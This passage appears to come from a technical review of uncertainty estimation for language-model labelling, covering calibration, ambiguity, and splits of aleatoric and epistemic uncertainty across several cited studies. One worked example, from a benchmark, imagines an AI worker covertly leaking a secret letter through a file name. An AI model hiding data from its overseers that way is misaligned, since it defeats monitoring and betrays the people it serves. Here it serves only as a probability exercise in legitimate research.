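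Chen and colleagues also include methods that prompt the model to judge whether its own answer is true, though their argument is weaker here. Their evidence is that answers with high and low self-ratings form separate clusters in the model's internal state, but perfectly accurate ratings could also produce such clusters. They exempt token-level entropy, comparisons between separately trained models, and classifiers trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong.

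One reply to the objection is that an uncertainty score should measure how strongly the model favors a label, whether or not the label is correct. If the model strongly favors a wrong label, a high confidence score is accurate and the error is in the model's prediction. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction but argue that a score used as a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones.

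In practice, consistency usually goes with correctness. In Goloburda and colleagues' test on clear questions, scores based only on agreement between answers reached 0.45 to 0.58, high enough to be useful. Chen and colleagues respond that such averages come mostly from easy cases and are a poor guide to the confident errors that matter most. They prefer to measure how many errors a score catches while wrongly flagging fewer than one in 1,000 correct answers.

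A project can review the labels that change between runs and also check a random sample of the stable ones, since a model can repeat the same error on every run. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and 400 of those errors recur on every run. If 3,000 texts get different labels on different runs, reviewing them all will find the other 600 errors. The remaining 7,000 labels are stable, but almost 6% of them are wrong. Checking 200 of these at random would find about 11 errors, enough to show that stable labels are not always accurate.

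### Silent commitment to one reading

An ambiguous text should leave a model uncertain, but the model can settle on one reading and answer as if there were no other. Goloburda and colleagues tested this by removing a key detail from each of their clear questions. A question about the Indo-Aryan language of the Jammu region became one about the language "mainly spoken in that region", with no region named. People checked all the rewritten questions and corrected more than a third of them. Any direct answer counted as an error, because the right response was to ask what the question meant.

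The models almost never asked. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.5% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 never did. The prompt instructed them to provide only the answer, so these rates don't show how often they would ask in ordinary conversation. The setup is closer to text classification, where the prompt normally asks for only a label.

Gemma-3-12B, the only model whose scores were plotted, had lower uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions than on questions it answered wrongly. A user who sent its most uncertain answers for review would therefore tend to see its factual mistakes before its unjustified guesses about what a question meant. Across all five models, the scores were worse at identifying errors when ambiguous questions were added to the clear ones.

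| Uncertainty score | Clear questions | Clear and ambiguous questions | Questions with several valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Questions with several valid answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", caused the opposite problem. If $N$ answers are equally good, a well-informed model may give each a probability of $1/N$ and look uncertain, even though any of them would be right. The same can happen with a classifier whose labels include near-synonyms such as "joy" and "amusement".

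The study covered question answering and no reasoning models, so its figures should not be applied to labelling. The same pattern is plausible there, though, and GPT-5.6's high stated confidence on the ChaosNLI texts that divided annotators looks like an example. Training on a single label per text may contribute. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Among pairs of annotators who labelled these posts differently, 73% had marked largely the same words as their reason. Training a classifier on the annotators' split votes instead of the majority label made it suitably uncertain about these posts, but no more accurate.

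### A preference for certain labels

A model may also favour a label regardless of the text. Suppose the words of a post support "hate" and "not hate" equally, but the model's score for "hate" is always 2 points higher than the text warrants. The softmax converts that difference into probabilities of 88% for "hate" and 12% for "not hate". Because the preference is the same on every run, it inflates confidence in one label without making the model's predictions unstable.

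*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model relabelling 7,838 human-labelled texts called 748 non-hateful texts hateful and 270 hateful texts non-hateful. The reported precision and recall imply that it mislabelled about 18% of the non-hateful texts and 7% of the hateful ones, so class size does not explain the imbalance. The model might have a built-in bias towards the label "hate", or it might use a broader definition of hate than the annotators did. The study did not measure the model's confidence, so it cannot show whether the model was confident when it made these errors.

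Models seem to avoid options meant for when the answer is uncertain. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 83% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 81%, close to perfect calibration. The researchers then replaced each right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, but its average confidence fell only to 69%. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time, with an average confidence of 86%.

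The wording of the new option was not quite accurate, because the questions contained as much information as before and only the correct answer was missing. A newer test, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), used clearer options. One read "None of the other answers is correct", and the prompt mentioned that such an option was available. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to choose a wrong answer in about 80 of 100 cases. The model, the questions and the wording all differed from the earlier test, so any of them could explain the improvement.

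A model may not use an "unclear" label even if the codebook includes one, and adding the label can change how the model assigns the others. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that models rarely picked "I don't know" when medical questions offered it as an option. When GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering, adding that option raised its rate of wrong answers by 7% on one set of questions and lowered it by 6% on another. These are exam questions with fixed options, so they resemble classification more than open conversation does, but they still differ from labelling real clinical notes.

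Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence hardly changed, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the clinical details had not changed and accuracy stayed about the same, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

### Misleading context

Retrieved documents can add to a model's knowledge or replace it. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 questions that came with supporting passages. Another model rewrote the passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Each test model then answered every question 15 times without a passage, 15 with the true one and 15 with the false one.

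Models answered most questions correctly after reading a true passage and wrongly after reading a false one. Zhou and colleagues examined questions that a model had mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong after reading a false passage. Measured epistemic uncertainty on these questions stayed low or fell, most sharply for Gemma3-12B, even though the passage conflicted with the model's own knowledge. It also fell when a true passage corrected a model's earlier mistakes. Confidence rose with how strongly the passage supported an answer, whether or not the passage was true.

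The measure itself deserves some caution. Zhou and colleagues treat the raw scores of the $K$ most likely tokens as amounts of evidence, $a_1$ to $a_K$, and compute

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

Higher scores lower the measured uncertainty. For the hotel review's scores of 4, 3 and 2, it is 3/12, or 0.25. Adding 10 to every score would reduce it to 0.07 but leave the softmax probabilities unchanged. A fall in this measure could therefore partly reflect a general rise in scores. The answers were still wrong, however uncertainty is measured, and because each false passage pointed to a particular answer, repeated samples would probably have agreed as well.

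In text classification, an outdated glossary entry or a mislabelled demonstration could mislead a model the way a false passage can. Deliberate changes to a text can also shift both the label a model assigns and its confidence in that label.

### Post-training

Language models first learn to predict text and then go through post-training, which rewards the kinds of answers that developers want. The reward can affect calibration. Suppose that, for texts of a certain kind, "positive" is the right label 60% of the time, and a model gives it the probability $q$. If the model draws its label at random from this distribution, it is right with probability

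$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

A reward for correct labels alone is highest at $q = 1$, so it pushes the model towards complete confidence. When the model instead learns to predict text, its average penalty is $-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.6$, the true frequency.

Chen and colleagues argue that training on human preferences pushes probabilities away from the truth because people prefer an authoritative tone. They cite work from 2022 and 2023, but newer results are more mixed. The three Claude models with the lowest calibration errors in Ibrahim and Zaki's study had all been through post-training and gave their confidence in words. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that developers may now reward accurate self-assessment, or that stronger classifiers have less uncertainty to misjudge. They cannot distinguish between these explanations because the companies do not publish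 enough about how they train their models.

One direct comparison tested a small open model, with 0.6 billion parameters, before and after training that rewarded calibrated decisions. Its median expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.144 to 0.128, and its confidence was still almost no help in telling right labels from wrong ones. A result from a model this small is weak evidence about what the same kind of training would do for a large one.

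## What the standard formulas for splitting uncertainty measure

A single label distribution does not show whether the text is ambiguous or the model lacks knowledge. To separate the two, researchers usually compare several models that fit the available data about equally well but may label a new text differently. They can train these models separately or imitate them by varying one model's prompt. The standard formula counts uncertainty within each model as aleatoric and disagreement between the models as epistemic.

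### Shared doubt and disagreement

Suppose $M$ models label one text, and model $m$ gives label $k$ the probability $p_{m,k}$. Averaging over the models gives $\bar p_k$, and the entropy of this average prediction is the total uncertainty:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log_2 \bar p_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\log_2 \bar p_k$$

Writing $\log_2 \bar p_k$ as $\log_2 p_{m,k} - \log_2 (p_{m,k}/\bar p_k)$ splits the total into two parts:

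$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log_2(p_k/q_k)$. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The mutual information is the average KL divergence of the models' distributions from their mean.

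*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) explains why the formula uses average entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. If we knew which model was right, the only uncertainty left would be that model's entropy, so it counts as aleatoric. Since we don't know, the formula averages the entropy over the models.

If one model splits its probability 90/10 between two labels and another splits it 50/50, their average is 70/30, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. The models' own entropies are 0.47 and 1 bit, which average 0.73. The difference, 0.15 bits, is the mutual information.

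| What the models predict | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half give 100/0, half give 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All give 95/5, favouring the wrong label | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

When all the models make the same mistake, the epistemic part is zero. For example, models that have learned "bear" only as an animal would all give the same wrong reading of a sentence that uses the slang meaning. If no model has learned a slang word and all of them give 50/50, the formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, although a glossary would settle the label. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many gaps. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that with only one model, the epistemic part is always zero.

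### Measuring against the truth

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use a different split, which compares a prediction $p$ with the true distribution of labels $p^*$:

$$-\sum_k p^*_k \log_2 p_k = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The left-hand side is the cross-entropy, the average penalty for the prediction when labels come from the true distribution. The entropy of that distribution is the aleatoric part, because no model can avoid it. The divergence is the epistemic part, the extra penalty for predicting the wrong probabilities. In text classification, the votes of a large pool of annotators can stand in for the true distribution.

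Votes only estimate the truth, however. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating the events that each text describes. In one task, a model has to judge whether an AI worker leaked a secret letter by writing it into a file name. The worker does this half the time. The secret letter then appears at a fixed position in the name, where there would otherwise be a random letter. Suppose the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and an "h" appears at that position. A leak would put an "h" there one time in 8, and chance would do so one time in 26, so the probability of a leak is

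$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/26} = \frac{26}{34} \approx 0.76$$

The entropy of this distribution is 0.79 bits. A model that answered 76% would have no epistemic error. An answer of 50% would have an entropy of 1 bit and an epistemic error of 0.21 bits. An answer of 99% would have an entropy of only 0.08 bits but an epistemic error of 0.79 bits, because it gives a coincidence a probability of only 1%.

The two definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give opposite results for the same predictions.

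| What the models predict | True distribution | Mutual information (bits) | Divergence of the average from the truth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
| All give 50/50 | 100/0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half give 100/0, half give 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 | 0 |
| Half give 100/0, half give 0/100 | 100/0 | 1 | 1 |
| All give 95/5 | 0/100 | 0 | 4.32 |

Calculating mutual information requires several models but not the true distribution, so a project can do it for any text. The divergence needs only one prediction and includes mistakes that all the models share, but calculating it requires the true distribution. A project can therefore use the divergence to test uncertainty scores on datasets where that distribution is known, but not to score new texts.

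It can also show whether extra information helps. In another of Dai and colleagues' tasks, models read a short memo and estimated the chance that reviewers would accept a paper. As the number of labelled examples in the prompt rose from 0 to 50, GPT-5.6 Luna's average epistemic error rose from 0.29 to 0.59 bits, while that of Jev, the commercial decision model, fell from 0.36 to 0.29. But Luna's response to extra examples varied a lot between tasks and runs.

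### Why entropy works when every text has one right label

Entropy depends only on the prediction, but in many tests it rises and falls with error. Tomov and colleagues prove that this must happen when every text has exactly one right label. The true label distribution then has an entropy of 0, and the epistemic error is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gives the right label. The error is 0.15 bits if that probability is 90%, 1 bit if 50%, and 4.32 bits if 5%.

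High entropy guarantees some error. With two labels, an entropy of at least 0.88 bits means that neither label has a probability above 70%. The right label therefore has a probability of at most 70%, so the error is at least $-\log_2 0.7$, or 0.51 bits.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. With two labels, an entropy of at most 0.29 bits means that the model gives one label a probability of at least 95%. The error is at most 0.07 bits if that label is right and at least 4.32 bits if it is wrong, so a model with a small average error cannot make many such mistakes. Suppose its average error is 0.3 bits and 80% of the texts have low entropy. Even if all the error came from confident mistakes, the model would be wrong on at most 0.3 / (4.32 × 0.8), or about 9%, of the low-entropy texts. As with calibration, though, a model with a small average error can still be confidently wrong far more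 often on a small group of texts, such as posts with slang.

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so high mutual information also implies error when every text has one right label. If the individual models are accurate and confident, their entropies are near zero, so mutual information nearly equals the entropy of the average prediction.

### Why the link breaks on ambiguous texts

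For the hotel review, the model's label distribution was 67/24/9. The model's error is 0 if people's labels divide in the same proportions, and $-\log_2 0.09$, or about 3.5 bits, if everyone chooses "negative". The prediction is the same in both cases, so anything calculated from it, including its entropy and its top probability, is also the same.

Tomov and colleagues extend this argument to any prediction over $K$ labels. The true distribution might match the prediction exactly, or the only right label might be the one the model gives the lowest probability. In the second case, that probability is at most $1/K$, so the error would be at least $\log_2 K$ bits. No function of the prediction alone can distinguish these two cases.

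The proof establishes what is possible but not how common it is. In a collection of mostly clear texts, entropy would still be a useful sign of error. It would also be useful if users knew that every text divided people evenly, though low entropy would then be the sign of error. But users rarely know how ambiguous their texts are. The proof also does not cover models trained to predict several people's labels for the same text, because they output more than one label distribution.

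Mutual information can also be high when the average prediction has zero error. This happens if half the models give 100/0, half give 0/100 and people are evenly divided. The example counts less against the formula than it seems to, because every individual model is badly wrong, and someone relying on one of them should take the disagreement as a warning. But a milder version occurs in practice. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree more on texts that divide people, and the standard formula would count that disagreement as epistemic.

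### A test on ambiguous questions

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a known distribution over those answers. They took 468 questions from the dataset MAQA and 2,553 from the dataset AmbigQA, and reworded them to ask for a single answer. They then searched English Wikipedia for passages that mentioned both the subject of the question and a possible answer, and had a language model check that each passage stated the fact. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so they took the true distribution to be 67% Elsa and 33% Anna.

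The researchers estimated each model's own distribution by sampling 30 answers to every question and grouping those with the same meaning. They then compared questions in pairs, and the table shows how often the question with the higher uncertainty score also had the larger epistemic error. Guessing would score 0.5. TriviaQA, the comparison dataset, has one right answer per question.

| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
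|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Probe of Gemma's internal activations | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information among the three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The results on MAQA are near-random. Those on AmbigQA are somewhat better, largely because many of its questions have one dominant answer. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores were higher when the error was smaller.

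Greater knowledge may make the problem worse. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the result for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues argue that this is because small models often know none of the right answers, so their high entropy does reflect ignorance.

The test's weakest part is its definition of the truth. Wikipedia counts measure how often people write about Elsa and Anna, and nobody has shown that a perfectly informed model would name them in that ratio. A model that always answered "Elsa" would never be wrong, yet its measured error would be about 1.3 bits, because the researchers assign a probability of 1% to any right answer missing from the samples. Counts from two other large text collections produced similar results, and allowing for errors in the counts lowered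 the scores further. These checks suggest that the counts are stable, but they don't show that a good model should match them.

The numbers also come from open question answering. The proofs cover any fixed set of labels, so they apply to text classification, but the size of the drop may differ there. Annotators' votes would be a more convincing ground truth than Wikipedia counts, because a classifier that gives 98% to a label half of people reject has misjudged how people read the text. Dai and colleagues' benchmark has both fixed labels and exact probabilities, but they did not use it to test whether entropy or mutual information indicates error.

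### Predicting wrong answers

Many users need to know only whether an answer is wrong, not whether the model's probabilities match the true distribution. Uncertainty scores are better at the first task. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) counted an answer as right if it matched any valid answer. They then measured how well each score identified the wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy reached 0.54 on clear questions and 0.30 on ambiguous ones. Goloburda and colleagues also found that allowing several valid answers weakened the scores but did not make them useless.

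Staliūnaitė and colleagues then trained a small network to estimate the probability that a question was ambiguous, and gave this estimate to the system that predicted errors. They did this in two ways, and the table shows the one that uses separate parts of the system for clear and ambiguous questions.

| Score for Qwen3-14B | AmbigQA: without ambiguity estimate | AmbigQA: with it | TriviaQA: without ambiguity estimate | TriviaQA: with it |
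|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy alone | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.759 |
| All six uncertainty scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.787 | 0.795 |

The estimate improved semantic entropy's results considerably but added little once the system had all six scores. The network was not very good at recognising ambiguity, with an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Yet its estimates helped more than the datasets' own ambiguity labels, which raised semantic entropy's result on AmbigQA only to 0.471. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this is because a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The estimates may instead contain other clues about which answers are wrong, which would make the study weaker evidence that separating out ambiguity is what improves error prediction. The researchers also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they reported results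 on, which may have inflated the gains.

### Objections to the entropy split

Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra of the standard formula but doubt that its parts measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that mutual information, the epistemic part, reflects conflict between models more than ignorance. In the earlier example of a community's use of "blues", a model that considered every rate of pill references equally likely had only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The other 0.72 bits counted as aleatoric, even though the model had learned nothing about how ambiguous the word is.

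Mutual information also depends on how close the models' probabilities are to 0% or 100%. It is 0.04 bits if their probabilities for a label are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, and 0.07 bits if they are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, although the models differ by just as much in both cases.

The aleatoric part can also include ignorance. When Wimmer and colleagues gave image classifiers more training data, estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four tests, although the test images were no clearer. Adding the two parts causes another problem at the start of learning. If a model that knows nothing has the maximum epistemic uncertainty, and the total has the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, even on an ambiguous text.

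### A split based on variance

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if the text's label is $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\theta_k$ be the probability that a randomly chosen model gives label $k$. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y_k)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta_k(1-\theta_k)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

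Adding this up over all the labels gives a total for the text, which is the disagreement formula from the section on changing labels, $1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2$, applied to the average prediction. The aleatoric part is the chance that two answers from the same model differ. The epistemic part is how much this chance rises when each answer comes from a separately chosen random model.

Suppose several models each assign probabilities to two labels, and uncertainty is measured as variance summed over the labels. If every model gives 50/50, the total uncertainty is 0.5, all of it aleatoric. If half the models give 100/0 and half give 0/100, the total is still 0.5, but all of it is epistemic. If every model gives 95/5 in favor of the wrong label, the total is only 0.095 and the epistemic part is zero, so the split doesn't reveal mistakes that all the models share.

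The variance formula fixes the problem of location, because a spread of 40 percentage points has the same variance wherever it lies. But it still gives a higher epistemic uncertainty for conflict (0.5 when the models assign probability 1 to opposite labels) than for ignorance (0.17 when every probability is equally likely).

Its main practical advantage is that it shows which labels are in doubt. For one tumour scan, the uncertainty in Sale and colleagues' system was low for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma, so a hospital could collect more expert labels for just those two. In four tests of how well the epistemic part detected unfamiliar images, the variance and entropy formulas differed in AUROC by at most 0.013. The choice of models probably matters more than the choice between these formulas.

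For a large language model, both formulas in principle require averaging over every version of the model that its training data could support. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, note that nobody has a practical way to estimate mutual information over the parameters of models this large. They approximate the epistemic variance from one model by calculating how much a predicted probability would change if the parameters changed slightly. On mathematics and logic problems, this estimate was slightly worse at predicting wrong answers than their two measures of aleatoric uncertainty. It also covers only versions close to the original model, which are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

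## Separating the two by varying the prompt, the examples or the model

The standard split compares several plausible models, and few projects can afford to train even two large language models. Researchers therefore vary something cheaper, such as the demonstrations in the prompt, the reading of the text or the choice among existing models. Most then apply the same subtraction. If $V$ is whatever varies and $p_v$ is the label distribution under one setting $v$,

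$$I(Y;V) = H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_v[p_v]\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_v\bigl[H(p_v)\bigr]$$

This is the mutual information from the standard formula, with $V$ in place of the choice of model. It measures how much the label $Y$ depends on $V$, and its interpretation depends on what $V$ is. A large value suggests that some models haven't learned enough if $V$ is the choice of model, or that a remark is ambiguous if $V$ is the reading of that remark.

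### Changing the demonstrations

In *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024) varied the demonstrations, which are the labelled examples in the prompt, while keeping the text and the model fixed. They drew several sets of demonstrations from the training data and put each set in a separate prompt. For each prompt, they collected ten answers using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations as the model writes. They added up the probabilities that these answers gave each label and rescaled the totals to sum to 1. This produces a matrix with one row per label and one column per set of demonstrations.

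One of their test sentences is "I have the feeling she was amused". With two labels, two sets of demonstrations and invented numbers, the matrix might look like this:

| | Demonstration set 1 | Demonstration set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Love | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 1 | 0.88 |

These are the numbers from the earlier example with two models, where the standard formula counted the average entropy (0.73 bits) as aleatoric and the remainder (0.15 bits) as epistemic. Ling and colleagues swap the names. They define aleatoric uncertainty as variation in the data, which here means the demonstrations, so they call the remainder aleatoric. They attribute any uncertainty under fixed demonstrations to the model and its settings, so they call the average entropy epistemic. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) pointed out this reversal in *Variational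 Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* and left the method out of their comparisons because of it.

The reversed names fit badly. A model may split evenly between labels for "Great, another meeting" whichever examples come before it, and the average entropy includes this ambiguity. The remainder arises mostly because a handful of examples does not fully define the task. More or better examples would reduce it, and people usually define epistemic uncertainty as the kind that can be reduced. The usual names are imperfect too, since the average entropy can still include ignorance.

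Ling and colleagues tested how well each score identified wrong labels on five classification datasets. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, when every label appeared at least once in the demonstrations.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Average entropy ("epistemic") | Remainder ("aleatoric") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, 6 labels | 59% | 0.689 | 0.721 | 0.693 |
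| Financial news, 3 labels | 54% | 0.649 | 0.804 | 0.659 |
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 94% | 0.679 | 0.851 | 0.697 |
| Grammatical or not | 85% | 0.613 | 0.727 | 0.682 |
| News topics, 4 labels | 84% | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.571 |

Average entropy did best on all five. This shows which score finds errors best, but not that the two scores measure different kinds of uncertainty. The comparison also omits the entropy of the average prediction, which is the total uncertainty, so it cannot show that splitting the total helped.

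Another of their experiments is evidence against the names of the two scores. They replaced the emotion demonstrations with examples from the grammar task and tested how well each score detected the change. If average entropy reflected the model and the remainder reflected the demonstrations, the remainder should have been the better detector. With Llama 2 13B, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.94 for average entropy.

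The method requires token probabilities, though Ling and colleagues also describe a version based on variance for models that do not provide them.

### Adding a hypothetical example

A project can also keep its labelled examples and estimate how well they define the task. In one theory, a model that reads such examples makes predictions as if it were averaging over all the hidden rules that could have produced them. The standard split then applies to rules instead of models, so the uncertainty that remains under each rule is aleatoric and disagreement between rules is epistemic. But nobody can list the rules or make the model use just one.

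Jayasekera and colleagues avoid this problem by adding an invented example to the prompt. Suppose the model has to classify whether "blues" means pills in a post. They would add a similar post to the demonstrations, labelled "pills" in one prompt and "music" in another, and measure the model's uncertainty about the original post each time. Either label settles the question if the model lacks only one fact about how the community uses the word, but one more label barely reduces the uncertainty if the community uses the word both ways.

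For an original text $x$, demonstrations $D$ and an extra text $z$, they compute

$$V_a = \sum_k P(k \mid z, D)\; H\bigl(Y \mid x, D, (z,k)\bigr)$$

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to label $k$ for the extra text. The second is the entropy of the prediction for the original text once the prompt includes the extra text with that label. If the theory holds, $V_a$ is never smaller than the aleatoric part, because one extra example may leave some doubt about the rule. Subtracting $V_a$ from the total therefore gives a lower bound on the epistemic part. The researchers try several extra texts and keep the lowest $V_a$. For written questions, they use another model's paraphrases of the original as the extra texts.

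Three possible beliefs about "blues" show how tight the bound is when the extra text is another post from the same community. The total uncertainty is 1 bit in every row.

| What the model believes | $V_a$ (bits) | Lower bound on epistemic part | Epistemic part under the standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always means pills or never does, with equal probability | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
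| It means pills exactly half the time | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, a single label moves the prediction only from 50% to 67% or 33%, so the bound misses most of the epistemic uncertainty.

The theory implies that the order of the demonstrations should not matter. In practice it does, so the researchers average predictions over several random orders. The theory also implies that adding a text should leave the original prediction unchanged after averaging over that text's possible labels, so they discard extra texts that violate this condition too strongly. A model could pass both checks and still not follow the theory.

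The method needs token probabilities and many calls to the model. With 20 paraphrases and two labels, each text requires 61 label distributions, each an average over several orders.

As expected, on artificial numerical data, estimated epistemic uncertainty was low near the demonstrations and fell as their number grew, while aleatoric uncertainty was highest where the classes overlapped. The method did less well on real questions. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 15 demonstrations from one set of yes-or-no questions and tested whether its uncertainty could be used to identify new questions from a different set. The epistemic estimate did better than total uncertainty in four of six pairings, with a best AUROC of 0.78. But its AUROC was below 0.5 in three of the six, meaning the estimate tended to be higher for familiar questions than for unfamiliar ones. The researchers caution that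 the sets may not differ enough in meaning for a fair test.

### Reading the task from inside the model

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, start from the same theory but look for the inferred task in the model's internal activations. They first identify which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, matter for a task. To do this, they shuffle the labels in a prompt, which usually makes the model's answers worse. They then replace one head's output at a time with its average output on correctly labelled prompts and measure the effect on the probability of the right answer. They keep the 20 heads with the largest effect.

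For a new prompt, they sum the outputs of those heads at the last token. They treat this sum, called a self-function vector, as a proxy for the task the model has inferred. They add it to the model's internal state about a third of the way through the network and compute the entropy of the new label distribution. This entropy is their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and they count the rest of the total uncertainty as epistemic.

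In theory, the aleatoric part is an average over many plausible tasks, but the method uses a single vector. On one set of questions, this changed the estimate by only about 2% compared with averaging over 50 random combinations of heads. With a single vector, though, the aleatoric estimate can exceed the total, which would make the epistemic part negative. The method also requires an open model, labelled examples for finding the heads, and separate tuning for each model.

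Chung and colleagues also designed tests to raise one kind of uncertainty at a time. To raise aleatoric uncertainty, they mislabel a growing share of the demonstrations. To raise epistemic uncertainty, they distort the question by rewording it and inserting stray symbols, as in "types of de@bris". A good aleatoric score should rise as they mislabel more demonstrations and stay flat as the distortion grows.

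The table shows how closely two scores followed each change. A value of 1 means the score always rose with the change, and 0 means there was no relationship. Total entropy does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, so a method that separates them should do better.

| Model | Wrong labels, news topics: total entropy | Vector | Wrong labels, emotions: total entropy | Vector | Distorted questions: total entropy | Vector |
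|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.739 | 0.746 | 0.242 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.148 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.730 | 0.741 | 0.369 | 0.358 | 0.115 | 0.076 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.767 | 0.731 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.517 | 0.487 | 0.295 | 0.289 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.659 | 0.645 | 0.318 | 0.311 | −0.039 | −0.021 |

On the two classification tasks, the vector beat total entropy in only four of ten comparisons, and their scores never differed by more than 0.04. Its advantage was clearer on multiple-choice questions about word categories, where it scored 0.798 for Llama 2 70B against 0.734 for total entropy.

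The distortion test is less convincing. For most of the models, total entropy barely rose as the distortion grew, so the stray symbols may have added little uncertainty of any kind. The paper also gives conflicting results for the pilot experiment behind this test, in which numerical inputs were moved away from the demonstrations. The main text reports that this raised epistemic uncertainty and left aleatoric uncertainty mostly unchanged, but an appendix reports the opposite.

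Wrong labels in the demonstrations also differ from ambiguity in the text. The question about debris still has one right answer, and a model that knows the word could ignore the bad examples. A third test comes closer to real ambiguity by using questions with two right answers and raising the share of demonstrations that also have two. In that test, the vector beat total entropy for all three Llama models, but its correlation fell from 0.64 for the smallest model to 0.29 for the largest.

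### Changing the reading of the text

One can measure ambiguity directly by varying what the text means. In 2024, Hou and colleagues proposed input clarification ensembling, in which a language model writes several clarified versions of an input and the model under test answers each one. For "Great, another meeting", one version might add that the speaker was pleased and another that the speaker was weary. If the model labels one "positive" and the other "negative" with certainty, the average of the two distributions has an entropy of 1 bit, and the average of their entropies is 0. The difference of 1 bit is the mutual information between the reading and the label, which Hou and colleagues count as aleatoric. If the model stays at 50/50 for both versions, they count the whole bit as epistemic.

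Jayasekera and colleagues object that this also reverses the usual definitions. The names make sense here, because the readings of the text vary while the rules and models used to label it stay the same.

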